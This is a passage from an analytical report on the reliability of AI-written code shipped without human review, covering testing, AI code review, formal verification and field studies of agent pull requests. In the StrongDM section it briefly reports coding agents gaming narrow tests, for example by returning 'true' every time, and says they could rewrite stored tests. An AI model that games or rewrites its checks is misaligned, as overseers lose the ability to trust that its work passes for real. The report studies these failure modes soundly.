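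A simple weighted average shows how large the effect can be. A user whose questions are 90% the easier kind can expect 87% correct answers, while a user with the opposite mix can expect 59%. HIP-LLM defines reliability as the probability of completing a given number of future tasks without a failure, which widens the relative gap. Over 10 independent tasks, that probability is 26% for the first mix and 0.5% for the second. These mixes, like those in HIP-LLM, are illustrative and were not measured from real users.

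Coding agents are just as sensitive to the mix of work. At the success rates in FeatureArc, a company whose work is 90% two-stage features and 10% features with five or more stages could expect about 40% success, and a company with the opposite mix about 6%. A benchmark's overall score depends on the mix its makers chose. A company can correct for this only if it knows its own mix and the makers publish separate results for each kind of task.

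The wording of a request can also matter. Zhao cites an experiment in which the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, a small older model, varied by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning. The effect may be much smaller for current coding agents, but a benchmark that words each task only one way does not measure it, and a company's employees will phrase the same request in many ways.

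For a program written by an agent, the profile of the program's users matters more than the profile of the agent's tasks. A company changing an existing service can estimate the user profile from its records, although Zhao warns that such records are incomplete and may contain few examples of important kinds of use. A new application has no records, so its first profile is a guess.

Zhao wants reliability claims to name the version, the users, the unit of use, the kind of failure and the level of confidence. For example, a company may accept a customer support assistant only if the 95% upper bound on the rate of serious failures is below 2.5% per billing conversation. By the formula above, 119 independent conversations without a serious failure would be enough. That is a modest amount of testing for a claim a manager could act on, and no leaderboard score has this form. But Zhao presents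 the approach as a research agenda, and the complete method still needs testing.

### Inputs that an attacker chooses

An operational profile gives little weight to inputs that ordinary users almost never send. That weighting is reasonable for accidental failures but misleading for security, because attackers look for those inputs.

The calculator that runs any text it receives as code would pass a test on 2,995 random samples of ordinary users' requests, because those users send only arithmetic. That result would support a failure probability of at most 0.1%. But an attacker who sends a command instead of a sum succeeds on the first attempt. An attacker's success depends on whether a harmful input exists and how hard it is to find, not on how common it is in ordinary use. A fault that ordinary use would trigger once in 5,000 years can cause damage today if someone triggers it on purpose.

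A company could add attacks to the profile, using the suspicious requests in its server logs. This would help against widespread automated attacks, but the frequency of attacks would change. Once someone publishes a working attack, an input nobody had sent before may arrive thousands of times a day. Zhao separates reliability from security for a similar reason, writing that reliability claims "complement, but do not replace" separate arguments about security. Those arguments require a deliberate search for harmful inputs, such as the exploits in BaxBench, although the share of programs that survive these exploits is only an upper bound on the share that are secure.

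### Conditions that test suites leave out

The operational profile covers conditions as well as inputs. If a tester runs 2,995 realistic requests one at a time on an idle machine, the result supports a claim about an idle machine. Test suites commonly leave out several conditions that a program meets in service:

- **Load.** A program that answers one request in a tenth of a second may run out of memory when thousands arrive together.
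- **Concurrency.** Two operations can overlap in a harmful order. Suppose one ticket is left. The program checks the stock for one customer, then for another, finds a ticket both times and sells it twice. A test that buys one ticket at a time will always pass.
- **Failing dependencies.** Programs rely on other services, which may answer late or not at all. If a payment service takes the money but its reply gets lost, a program that simply tries again may charge the customer twice.
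- **Real data.** Test data are usually small and tidy. Real databases contain empty fields, records in formats from ten years ago, and tables so large that a search takes minutes.
- **Configuration.** Servers differ in hardware, software versions, permissions and settings. Twenty on/off settings alone allow more than a million combinations.

Many companies test some of these conditions, especially load, but the results are hard to turn into an estimate of reliability. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that software failures come from particular, non-obvious combinations of events, not from too much of one identifiable stress. An engineer can build a bridge to carry twice the expected weight and trust it under normal traffic, but software has no such margin. Littlewood and Strigini therefore saw stress tests mainly as a way to find bugs.

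### The Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026

A recent Microsoft outage shows how a fault can go undetected through a load test and then months of real use. Most users of the email service Exchange Online could not reach their mailboxes from 16:20 UTC on 12 November 2026 until 16:10 the next day, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*.

Microsoft (2026), in its final incident report of 20 November, attributes the failure to a hidden defect in Windows on its gateway servers, which connect users to Exchange Online and other services. The defect was specific to the configuration that Exchange Online uses. Together with press accounts of Microsoft's preliminary report, this gives the following sequence:

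1. In July, Microsoft installed a Windows update made specifically for the gateway servers. As Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, reports, it passed load testing and ran worldwide for more than three months without problems.
2. Under heavy load, the update caused lock contention, in which tasks hold each other up because they need something that only one of them can use at a time. This gets worse on machines with more processor cores, and the load tests had focused on weaker machines with fewer cores.
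3. On 12 November, three conditions coincided. Some servers were out of service, traffic from the meeting service Teams had moved to the same gateways, and North American use was at its peak.
4. Overloaded servers stopped responding. The system automatically moved their traffic to healthy servers, which then failed in the same way. In under two hours, more than 80% had stopped responding, according to Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026).

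Microsoft describes the three conditions, even in combination, as normally "within normal operating parameters". The tests therefore missed an ordinary busy day on the hardware the company was using. Deccan Chronicle's *Bug Behind Microsoft Outage Lurked Undetected in Data Centres Since July* (2026) reports that Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive, gave the same explanation, that traffic and hardware in the company's labs did not match what the servers later met. The preliminary report attributed the reduced capacity to an unrelated problem, but the final report attributed it to planned maintenance.

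Microsoft's statement of 13 November, quoted in Windows Central's *Microsoft apologizes for outage affecting Outlook, Teams, and Microsoft 365*, calls the outage "a technical issue not related to cyber or AI / agents". The outage is therefore evidence about testing code from any source, not evidence that AI-written code is worse than human code.

By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, three months of trouble-free running at a company of Microsoft's size gives an observer with no other knowledge only an even chance of another three trouble-free months. The formula assumes that conditions stay the same.

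A human reviewer might well have missed the problem too, since it appeared only with many cores and heavy traffic. Human review may protect less against faults of this kind than against a missing login check. A company comparing supervised with unsupervised production should not assume that a reviewer would have prevented every outage.

The recovery still depended on engineers finding the cause and writing an update that restored the earlier behaviour, because Microsoft's usual tools for undoing a change could not quickly reverse one that was months old. If nobody has read the code of a failing system, either an agent has to do this work or a person has to learn the code during the outage.

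### Benchmarks for integration and diagnosis

SWE-bench and similar benchmarks grade changes to code, but not the work of connecting systems or diagnosing their failures. APEX-SWE, a benchmark from the company Mercor, reports results in two areas closer to this work: integration, which means making separate systems work together, and observability, which means working out what is happening inside a running system from its logs and measurements.

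Mercor's *Opus 5 tops the APEX-Agents leaderboard* reports a pass@1 of 54.7% for Claude Opus 5 on APEX-SWE, which put it second overall and first in integration. Anthropic has since released stronger models, so agents can now do better than this. But an agent with this score fails almost half of the tasks on its first attempt, so a company that left all such work to it would be taking a considerable risk.

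Even a pass on a task of this kind, such as connecting a shop to a payment service, does not show how often the connection will fail over a year as replies arrive late and settings change.

A single-attempt score may understate an agent's ability to diagnose failures. When an agent writes a new feature, it often has no reliable way to tell whether the result is right. During an outage, everyone can see whether the service has recovered, so an agent can try repairs until one works. But each wrong attempt takes time and may do further damage. An apparent recovery may also not last. In November, waiting traffic overwhelmed Microsoft's servers again as soon as they came back online.

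## Automatic checks used in place of human review

A fault in a program does no harm until it reaches users, so the best argument for unsupervised production depends on the whole process a change goes through, not just the model that writes it. Human reviewers miss faults too. If a company's automatic checks stop enough faults and limit the damage from the rest, its users may be no worse off than if a person had read every line, even if the model has a mediocre benchmark score.

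Suppose 10 of every 100 changes are faulty, and a company has three automatic checks that each stop half of the faults. If the checks miss faults independently, on average 1.25 of the 10 get through. If all three miss the same faults, 5 get through, and the second and third checks add nothing. An argument that automatic checks can replace human review therefore needs evidence about how many faults each check catches and whether different checks miss different ones.

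### Review by another model

In AI code review, a model receives a proposed change, sometimes with the rest of the project, and writes comments or a verdict. It can catch mistakes that no test covers. This is especially useful for logic bugs, where software breaks an unwritten rule about how it should behave, because these bugs rarely cause a crash or other signs that automatic tools detect. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways of using language models to find logic bugs and reports that the simplest worked best.

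Published bug-detection rates for AI reviewers are low, although newer models have since overtaken the ones tested. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) traced bugs from SWE-bench Verified back to the pull requests that had apparently introduced them. They kept 174 cases in which a language model judged that a reviewer could spot the bug from the code, and had AI reviewers examine those pull requests. The best reviewers, which used GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini and criticised their own drafts, mentioned the known bug about 33% of the time. For the most severe bugs, the figures were 46% and 49%. Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, mentioned the known bug only 8.1% of the time, even though 78% of its comments were useful. A team could easily trust such a reviewer for its useful comments without noticing how many bugs it misses.

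The true rates may be somewhat higher because the tracing method finds the pull request that last changed the faulty lines, which is not always the one that caused the fault.

Pereira and colleagues conclude that such agents should assist human reviewers rather than decide what to merge. But their data don't show that people would do better. The projects had merged all of these pull requests, so any human review at the time had missed all 174 bugs. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) instead uses problems that human reviewers had flagged and measures how many of them AI also finds. Eight leading models found 15% to 31% of them when they saw only the changed lines. People would score 0% on the first benchmark and 100% on the second because of how the researchers chose the cases. The results suggest that AI and human reviewers notice different things, but they don't show which would catch more faults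 in new code.

A longer prompt doesn't necessarily help an automated reviewer. All eight models Kumar tested did better with the changes and a short summary than when the prompt also included details of the tests and of how the code runs. Automated reviewers may still miss defects after several rounds of review. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) tested existing review tools in that setting and found that they consistently missed many defects.

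AI reviewers also flag correct code as faulty. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that more detailed prompts can make this error more common, because they push the model to look for faults that aren't there. A human author can ignore a mistaken comment, but in an unsupervised process the comment may block a good change or cause an agent to break it.

### Whether the reviewer shares the author's errors

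If a model misunderstood a task when it wrote the code, it may make the same mistake when it reviews the code. A common remedy is to use a different company's model as the reviewer.

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested code review by language models on 116 recent programming-contest problems. One model wrote a solution to each problem. A reviewer then read the problem and the solution, without running any code, and submitted either the same program or a corrected one.

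| Writer | Reviewer | Solved before review | Solved after review | Repaired | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 83 | 104 | 26 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 83 | 98 | 21 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 106 | 96 | 3 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 106 | 106 | 3 | 3 |

GPT-5.5 repaired 21 of its own 33 failures, so a model can find many of its own mistakes on a second look. Claude Opus 4.7 had only 10 failures, and GPT-5.5 repaired no more of them than Claude did and broke 13 correct solutions. In this experiment, how capable the reviewer was mattered more than whether it came from another company.

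The benefit of the best pairing is also smaller than it looks. When Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed GPT-5.5's work, the pair solved 104 problems at $0.44 each, while Claude Opus 4.7 alone solved 106 at $0.23 each. A company with access to both models would have done better to let Claude Opus 4.7 write the code.

These reviewers rewrote programs, while a reviewer used as a gate only has to reject the bad ones. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, measured detection separately from repair. He planted 150 errors in ten pieces of code, ten tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all written by a Claude model. Two separate reviews by the same Claude model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did about as well as the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer.

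Two sessions with the same model shared 52% of all the errors that either found, while two different models shared less, between 37% and 46%. Song cautions that this comparison describes the overlap and doesn't test whether the models' errors are correlated. Planted errors may also be easier or harder to find than the mistakes models make naturally.

Song cites a 2025 analysis by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 language models. On one set of benchmarks, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If the questions have four options, random wrong answers would match a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models made more similar errors, so a second model could become a less independent check on the first as models improve.

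### Held-out usage scenarios

StrongDM, a security infrastructure company, relies mainly on a different check. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026), by the company's co-founder, describes how its AI team began in July 2025 with a rule against writing code by hand. The agents soon started gaming narrow tests, for example by writing code that always returned "true". They could also easily rewrite tests stored with the code.

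The team therefore wrote scenarios, each describing something a user wants to do from start to finish. They often kept these outside the codebase. Software runs the product through each scenario, and a language model judges the result. The team's measure, "satisfaction", is the share of observed runs that would probably satisfy the user.

StrongDM's products work with other companies' services, so the team also built what it calls a Digital Twin Universe, a set of working imitations of services such as Slack, Jira and the login service Okta. The team can run its products against these imitations thousands of times an hour and simulate failures that would be dangerous to cause in the real services.

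Scenarios can catch faults that tests of single functions miss, such as two parts of a product that work separately but not together. They can also cover some conditions that ordinary test suites leave out, such as a service that replies late. At thousands of runs an hour, StrongDM could soon complete the 2,995 failure-free runs needed to support a failure rate of at most one in 1,000. However, this would require the runs to be a random sample of real use and the judge to detect every failure, and McCarthy gives no evidence of either.

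The imitations can be wrong too. Since StrongDM forbids hand-written code, agents presumably wrote them. If an agent misunderstands how Okta reports a suspended account, it may build the same mistake into both the product and the imitation, and every scenario will pass.

A held-out scenario, like any test, becomes weaker evidence once an agent has used its result to revise the code. StrongDM's agents keep working until their results "converge", so its scenarios may have this problem unless the team reserves some for a final check.

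### Staged release with automatic rollback

Some faults appear only in real use. In a staged release, a company sends a small share of its traffic to the new version and watches for crashes, error messages and slow replies. If these exceed a set limit, software automatically returns everyone to the old version (a rollback). Otherwise the share grows in steps until everyone has the new version.

Sending a small share of traffic to a new version first works well for catching failures that are frequent and visible. Suppose a service has 10,000 uses a day and sends 1% of them to the new version. A fault that affects one use in 20 has a 99.4% chance of appearing on the first day, and will affect only about five uses that day. A fault that affects one use in 1,000 has about a 10% chance of appearing that day. The company would have to wait 30 days for a 95% chance of seeing it, which is impractical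 if agents release several changes a day. Large services can detect rare faults much faster because even 1% of their traffic is many requests.

The monitoring software also has to detect the failure. If a shop's software refunds the wrong amount, the customer still gets a normal reply. The insecure version of Home Assistant's error log would have loaded normally for anyone who requested it, so nothing would have triggered a rollback. A rollback restores the old program but can't recover leaked data or, by itself, reverse a payment.

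Some faults, like the one behind Microsoft's November outage, also cause trouble only when certain conditions occur, and by then a quick rollback may no longer be possible.

The team behind OpenAI's agent-written internal product similarly relies on fast repair in place of some advance checking. Lopopolo writes that few checks can block a merge, because in a team with so many changes "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". He adds that this would be irresponsible in a team that produces fewer changes. The reasoning holds for a broken button in an internal tool, but not for a leak of customer records, where the damage is done before the correction. Neither Lopopolo nor McCarthy reports what share of faulty changes monitoring caught after release, or how many users encountered a fault before monitoring caught it.

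### Formal proof

Tests and staged releases check a limited number of cases, while a formal proof can cover every case within stated limits. The proof starts from a specification, a precise statement of what a program must or must never do. A person or an AI system writes a proof that the program meets the specification, and a small program called a proof checker verifies every step.

In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argues that language models are well suited to writing proofs. If a model writes an invalid proof, the proof checker rejects it and the model tries again, so nobody has to trust the model. He would much rather have AI prove its code correct than have people review it. If AI could do that, he would prefer its code to code written by hand.

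Cost was the main obstacle, because such proofs used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that this has changed. In work with the company Theorem, Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project, as Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, reports. OSS-Fuzz runs fuzz tests, which feed a library huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watch for crashes. A Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), gives details of the method:

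1. The proofs are about machine code for RISC-V, a type of processor, rather than the source code that programmers write. This means that they also cover mistakes that a compiler introduces when it translates the source code.
2. Software turns an existing fuzz test into a specification. It requires that the test program never crash with a memory error, whatever input of up to 64 MB it receives.
3. Claude writes a proof for the proof checker Rocq. The proofs come to about 180 million lines in total.

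A memory error occurs when a program reads or writes outside the memory it should use, and attackers can often exploit such errors. While working on the proofs, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of faults that fuzz tests had missed, including one in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

The proof covers every possible 64 MB input, which is a much stronger guarantee than any number of passing tests. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so a fuzz test could try only a tiny fraction of them.

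It also has definite limits:

- It doesn't cover inputs larger than 64 MB.
- It covers only the parts of a library that the fuzz test uses. An application may call other functions, or call the same ones in a different way.
- It leaves out faults that involve several threads (tasks running at once), code that a program loads from shared libraries when it runs, and misbehaving hardware.
- It applies to the RISC-V version. Most servers use other processors, such as x86, for which Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, describes similar but earlier-stage work. He notes that x86 is harder to model.

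The most important limit is that memory safety doesn't guarantee correct output. A library that unpacks compressed files could return the wrong contents every time without making a memory error. To rule that out, someone has to specify what the right contents are.

In one case, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of the compression library zlib follows its published standard. In another, it wrote an interpreter (a program that runs other programs) for part of the Python language and proved that it matched a formal description of how Python behaves. The second case is closer to unsupervised production because Claude wrote both the code and the proof. The researchers still compared the interpreter with the standard one on more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs. The results agreed for 99.95% of the programs and differed for roughly 850. According to OpenNET, the differences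 were known edge cases. The proof could not have revealed them if the formal description left them out.

### Why someone still has to read the specification

A specification can be wrong in simple ways. For example, it might require a program to return a list of orders sorted by date. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, because an empty list is never out of order. The specification must also require the list to contain every order exactly once.

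Proofs about larger projects also depend on specifications that could be wrong. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026), from a team at Google and Google DeepMind, describes AI-written proofs about the code behind the encrypted messaging service Signal. The 6.5 million lines of proof depend on about 26,000 lines that the proof checker accepts without checking, which contain the specifications and a description of how the processor works. A reviewer would have to read only about one of these lines for every 250 lines of proof. But a mistake in them could make the proofs meaningless, so a person guided the agent that wrote the specifications.

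Other projects also kept people in this role. Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST*, used 1,595 agent sessions to prove properties of part of a compression library, and humans kept authority over the specifications throughout. In Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, people had to audit every definition line by line. The auditing became the main bottleneck, partly because Claude's definitions were hard to read.

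Proofs about parts of a system can also give too much confidence in the whole. Two companies announced in 2025 that they would formally verify all the core components of SP1 Hypercube, software that produces cryptographic evidence that another program ran correctly. *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) describes a bug in the system and explains that the verification had established strong security properties for only certain parts. Keles is very optimistic about formal verification but warns in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026) that people use "formally verified" to mean many different things.

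Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, distinguish finding bugs from proving correctness. In their example, Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, asked Claude Opus 5.5 to describe an Anthropic software kit in a formal language and got 16 pull requests that fixed bugs. The fixes are useful, but they don't show that the remaining code is correct, because nobody had established that the model's description was right. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells formal verification, so they have an interest in experts being needed, but the Signal and liblzma projects support their point.

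Formal proof is the strongest available substitute for reading code when people can state exactly what the code must do, as with compression or encryption. It helps less with business software, where the hard part is often deciding what the program should do. If a company misstates its refund policy in the specification, software proven to match that specification will still issue the wrong refunds.

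### Companies that ship code nobody has read

Two companies have described in some detail how they work without requiring a person to read the code. StrongDM, the stricter of the two, forbids people to write or review code. People decide what the product should do and which scenarios it has to handle, and agents do the rest. Willison (2026), a software developer who saw a demonstration, compares it to the "Dark Factory" level of AI adoption, where nobody looks at the code.

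McCarthy also suggests that engineers should each spend at least $1,000 a day on AI models. He writes that since an October 2024 Claude model, long agent runs have begun to "compound correctness rather than error". In FeatureArc, agents failed most later stages after a first failure, which seems to contradict this. But those agents never learned that they had failed, while StrongDM's agents get results from the scenarios. McCarthy's claim could be true of a process with good feedback, but he publishes no data to support it.

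His account omits satisfaction scores, defect rates, outages and security test results, and doesn't compare the software with code that people reviewed. These omissions matter more because StrongDM makes security products, whose worst faults may not show up in any user's scenario. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* raises a separate concern that existing regulation isn't prepared for software whose makers haven't examined the code.

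In OpenAI's account, Lopopolo reports that three engineers, later seven, merged about 1,500 pull requests in five months, and he estimates that the work took a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand. Codex reviews its own changes, requests reviews from other agents, and revises the code until they approve it. It can also start the product, operate it like a user, read its logs, and record a video of a bug before and after the repair.

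Lopopolo describes human review as optional and says an agent escalates to a person when a decision needs human judgement. He doesn't say how many of the 1,500 pull requests a person read, so the project may have been partly supervised. Secondary accounts sometimes make the process sound stricter. ZenML's *Zero Human-Written Code*, for example, lists "zero human code reviews" as one of the team's core rules.

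Hundreds of people at OpenAI and some outside testers have used the product. That is good evidence that a team can build and run a large, useful program this way, but weaker evidence about its reliability. Lopopolo writes that the product "ships, deploys, breaks, and gets fixed", but doesn't say how often it breaks, how serious the failures are or whether anyone has tested its security. Colleagues using an internal test version are also likely to tolerate more faults than paying customers would.

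Both companies have reasons to present the approach favourably, since OpenAI sells Codex and StrongDM was promoting its new way of working. Lopopolo warns that Codex's ability to take a feature from request to merge depends heavily on the tools his team built around it, and that other teams should not expect the same results without a similar investment.

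## What happened where AI-written code was deployed

StrongDM and OpenAI say little about how often their agents' code fails in use, but open-source projects keep a public record of each change, who submitted it and what happened to it later. In 2026, several research teams used these records to check whether agents' changes cause more trouble than people's after a project accepts them, and the teams reached conflicting conclusions.

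### Five agents compared with people

Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, followed pull requests from OpenAI's Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. The comparison worked as follows:

1. Kraishan took 33,596 agent pull requests from AIDev, a public dataset. They date from December 2024 to July 2025 and come from projects that more than 100 GitHub users had starred (bookmarked).
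2. For the human baseline, Kraishan took 4,027 pull requests from the same months, drawn from 810 projects that also had agent pull requests. A cap on the number per project kept any one project from dominating.
3. Software searched the added lines for patterns that often indicate a security weakness, such as a password written into the code. This covered the 8,933 pull requests with code in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript.
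4. For each merged pull request, Kraishan found the file it had changed most and collected all changes to that file over the next 90 days. A later change counted as a revert (an undoing of earlier work) if its message was worded like one.

| Author | Share merged | Median size in lines | Revert within 90 days | Odds ratio against humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 76% | 52 | 11.5% | – |
| Codex | 83% | 63 | 6.1% | 0.50 (0.44 to 0.57) |
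| Devin | 54% | 61 | 14.5% | 1.31 (1.11 to 1.54) |
| GitHub Copilot | 43% | 76 | 12.5% | 1.10 (0.93 to 1.31) |
| Cursor | 65% | 96 | 11.4% | 1.00 (0.79 to 1.25) |
| Claude Code | 59% | 495 | 10.5% | 0.90 (0.60 to 1.36) |

The odds of a revert are its probability divided by the probability of no revert, and an odds ratio below 1 means fewer reverts than for people. Only Codex and Devin differed clearly from the human baseline, and in opposite directions. Kraishan concludes that it makes little sense to treat "AI-generated code" as one category. The pooled figures support this. About 8% of all the agents' merged pull requests had a revert, which is below the human rate, but three quarters of those pull requests came from Codex. Without Codex, the rate is 13%.

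On security, 2.9% of the agents' pull requests contained at least one suspicious pattern, compared with 4.6% of people's. Claude Code was the exception at 9.5%, though its pull requests were also far larger. The rates per line of code were similar across all groups.

Kraishan also reports that no agent's code needed more follow-up work per changed line than human code, and that Claude Code's needed much less. This measure counts later changes to the main file per 100 lines in the pull request, so a big pull request gets a low figure almost automatically. The human median was about ten times Claude Code's (5.3 against 0.5), but Claude Code's pull requests were also about ten times as long, and the total number of follow-up changes hardly differed.

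The revert figures have problems too. Kraishan describes no check that a revert undid the pull request in question, and on a busy file it may have undone someone else's work. The revert comparison also isn't fully matched by project. The 810 shared projects contain only 9,750 agent pull requests, so at least 8,000 of the 17,756 Codex pull requests in the comparison came from projects with no human baseline. Codex's low revert rate could partly reflect the projects people used it on. Kraishan acknowledges that people also choose which agent gets which task, so differences in results may come from the tasks rather than the agents.

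### Follow-up fixes favour people

In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) used the same dataset and found that agents' changes needed fixing more often than people's. They looked for later pull requests that were labelled as fixes, arrived within 30 days and edited at least one of the same files. They then used a language model to judge whether each one repaired a problem the earlier change had introduced. A human checked 60 of the fixes the model had confirmed and agreed with the model on 54.

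Of the agents' merged pull requests, 22.9% had a possible fix, but only 4.5% had one that this second step confirmed. Kraishan's reverts had no such step, so many of them may also be false matches.

Over the same period, 3.7% of agents' merged changes and 2.3% of people's had a confirmed fix. Within the same projects, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes as for people's (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). This is a real but modest disadvantage, about 13 extra fixes per 1,000 merged changes. The agent that made the original change also opened the repair in 70% of cases, and a person opened it in 27%.

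The agents' order also differed between the two studies. Codex had the fewest reverts in Kraishan's study but the highest rate of confirmed fixes in the other (5.5%), while Devin had the most reverts and a fix rate of 3.7%. The studies cover different projects and lengths of time, and a fix is less serious than a revert, but a company still couldn't tell from this evidence which of the two agents is safer.

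Averaging the two results on how agents compare with people would be misleading. The fix study deserves more weight because it compares people and agents within the same projects and checks what each repair was for.

### Defects and vulnerabilities traced to AI tools

For *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) ran code analysers before and after 302,579 changes attributed to AI tools in 6,299 projects. About 9% of the changes introduced at least one problem. Of these problems, 89% were matters of style or structure, such as unused variables, 6% were likely bugs and 5% were possible security weaknesses. The researchers checked a sample of the reported problems by hand and found that about 86% were real.

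One of the bugs was in Firecrawl, a popular tool for collecting text from websites. Devin added a call that passed an undefined variable, "cache", so the program crashed whenever it reached that line. The maintainer took 42 days to fix it. Across all the projects, 22.7% of the problems remained in the latest version.

AI-written changes fixed slightly more style and structure problems than they introduced, but they introduced about 1.5 security problems for each one they fixed. Liu and colleagues did not analyze human changes the same way, so their results can't show whether people would have done better.

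*The Quiet Contributions* (2026) covers agents' "silent" pull requests, which drew no comments. It found that 98.5% of them left the number of vulnerabilities in the project unchanged. A pull request that fixed one vulnerability and introduced another would also count as leaving the number unchanged.

Researchers at Georgia Tech's SSLab trace published vulnerabilities to the code changes that introduced them and look for an AI tool's signature, such as a co-author tag. Their *Vibe Security Radar* listed 78 such cases among 46,831 security advisories by 24 March 2026. Only 24% of the advisories came with a fix, and without one it is hard to find the change that introduced the flaw. Monthly counts are rising. Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* reports 35 cases in March 2026, more than in all of 2025. But the amount of AI-written code was growing too, so the rise doesn't show that the code got less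 secure.

The figure of 78 out of 46,831 is a lower bound on the vulnerabilities caused by AI, not a ratio, Hanqing Zhao of Georgia Tech told The Register (*Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*). For example, the agent software OpenClaw has more than 300 advisories and appears to be largely AI-written, but most of the signatures that identify AI-written code are gone, so the team could confirm only about 20 cases.

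### Why field results look milder than benchmarks

Confirmed fixes followed 4.5% of merged changes, well below the 15% to 20% of passing patches that Yu and colleagues found to be wrong on SWE-bench Verified. The two figures are compatible because a fault counted towards the first only if someone noticed it and repaired it within 30 days, while Yu and colleagues used new tests to look for faults.

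Projects also rejected many changes before they could do harm. They merged about 71% of the agent pull requests in Kraishan's data. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a study in which 35.7% of rejected agent pull requests were clear failures by the agent. If that share holds for all the unmerged ones, about one in ten agent pull requests was a clear failure that was never merged. In unsupervised production, some of those failures would have been deployed, depending on what the automatic checks caught.

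The security results differ even more between benchmarks and field studies. Claude Fable 5.1 left a known flaw in 57% of its working solutions in the Agent Security League, while Kraishan found suspicious patterns in 2.9% of agents' pull requests. Every League task contains a trap, but most everyday changes probably don't. A pattern search also can't detect a missing login check, which was the danger in the Home Assistant task. The field studies therefore give little reason to doubt the security benchmarks.

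Results from deployed code count against the strongest pessimism about ordinary changes. Although two thirds of agents' starting points in SWE-Maintain already failed earlier tests, accepted agent code in popular projects needed only slightly more visible repair than human code.

### What engineering leaders report

A survey from autumn 2026 reported much worse results. According to InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026), Undo, which sells debugging tools, paid for the survey, and the research firm Coleman Parkes carried it out. In July and August, Coleman Parkes asked 300 senior engineering leaders how they worked and what problems they had met. They all worked at large American and British companies that develop critical software on complex codebases.

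Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *AI code causes real world production outages* that 81% of the leaders surveyed said their organisations had had a production incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months. The leaders estimated that 35% of AI-generated code reached production before their teams fully understood it. They also reported that engineers spent 16.9 hours a week debugging and 9.8 hours producing code, and 79% said releases were no faster than before AI.

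In both headlines, AI code causes failures, but these answers can't establish that. "Linked to" can mean that AI-written code caused an outage, that an engineer followed bad advice from a chatbot, or only that a team using AI had an outage. Nearly all software teams now ship AI-generated code, according to Cawley (2026, *Nearly all software teams admit to shipping AI-generated code*), so it is easy to find outages linked to AI in the last sense.

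The 81% is also a share of companies, not of code changes. Suppose a company releases 10,000 AI-written changes in six months and one in 5,000 causes an incident. The company then has an 86% chance of at least one incident. If it released 10,000 human-written changes instead, and those failed twice as often, the chance would be 98%. Most companies could therefore report an AI-linked incident even if AI-written code were safer than human-written code.

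The figure for code that teams did not fully understand has no comparison with human-written code either. Engineers also release human-written code they only partly understand, especially in old systems. The survey is better evidence that unread or partly read code is already common in important software and that the people responsible are worried about it, which benefits Undo.

### Moltbook's open database

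Individual incidents can show how a failure happened. Moltbook is a social network for AI agents that attracted wide attention in January 2026. Its founder, Matt Schlicht, said publicly that he hadn't written a line of its code and that AI had built it from his design.

Moltbook kept its data with Supabase, a hosted database service. An application that uses Supabase can safely include a public key in the code it sends to visitors' browsers, as long as the database has rules for which records each visitor may see. Moltbook had no such rules. In *Hacking Moltbook*, the security company Wiz reports that its researchers found the key within minutes of browsing the site and could then read and change the whole database, which held 1.5 million access tokens for agents' accounts, 35,000 email addresses and thousands of private messages.

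Wiz reported the fault to Moltbook on 31 January. The first repair blocked access to some of the data, but Wiz could still edit other users' posts and then found more exposed tables. The full fix took four rounds of repairs and a little over three hours. Wiz sells security products, but another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, found the same fault independently. Schlicht did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to a news agency report carried by Carrier Management (2026).

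This is the clearest published example of the danger that BaxBench and the Agent Security League test for. The site worked as intended for ordinary users, so it would have passed functional tests. The case is not quite proof about unsupervised production, because Schlicht said that he wrote no code, which leaves open whether he read any. People who write their own code also omit such rules, and one case can't show whether they or AI models do so more often.

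### Amazon's disputed outages

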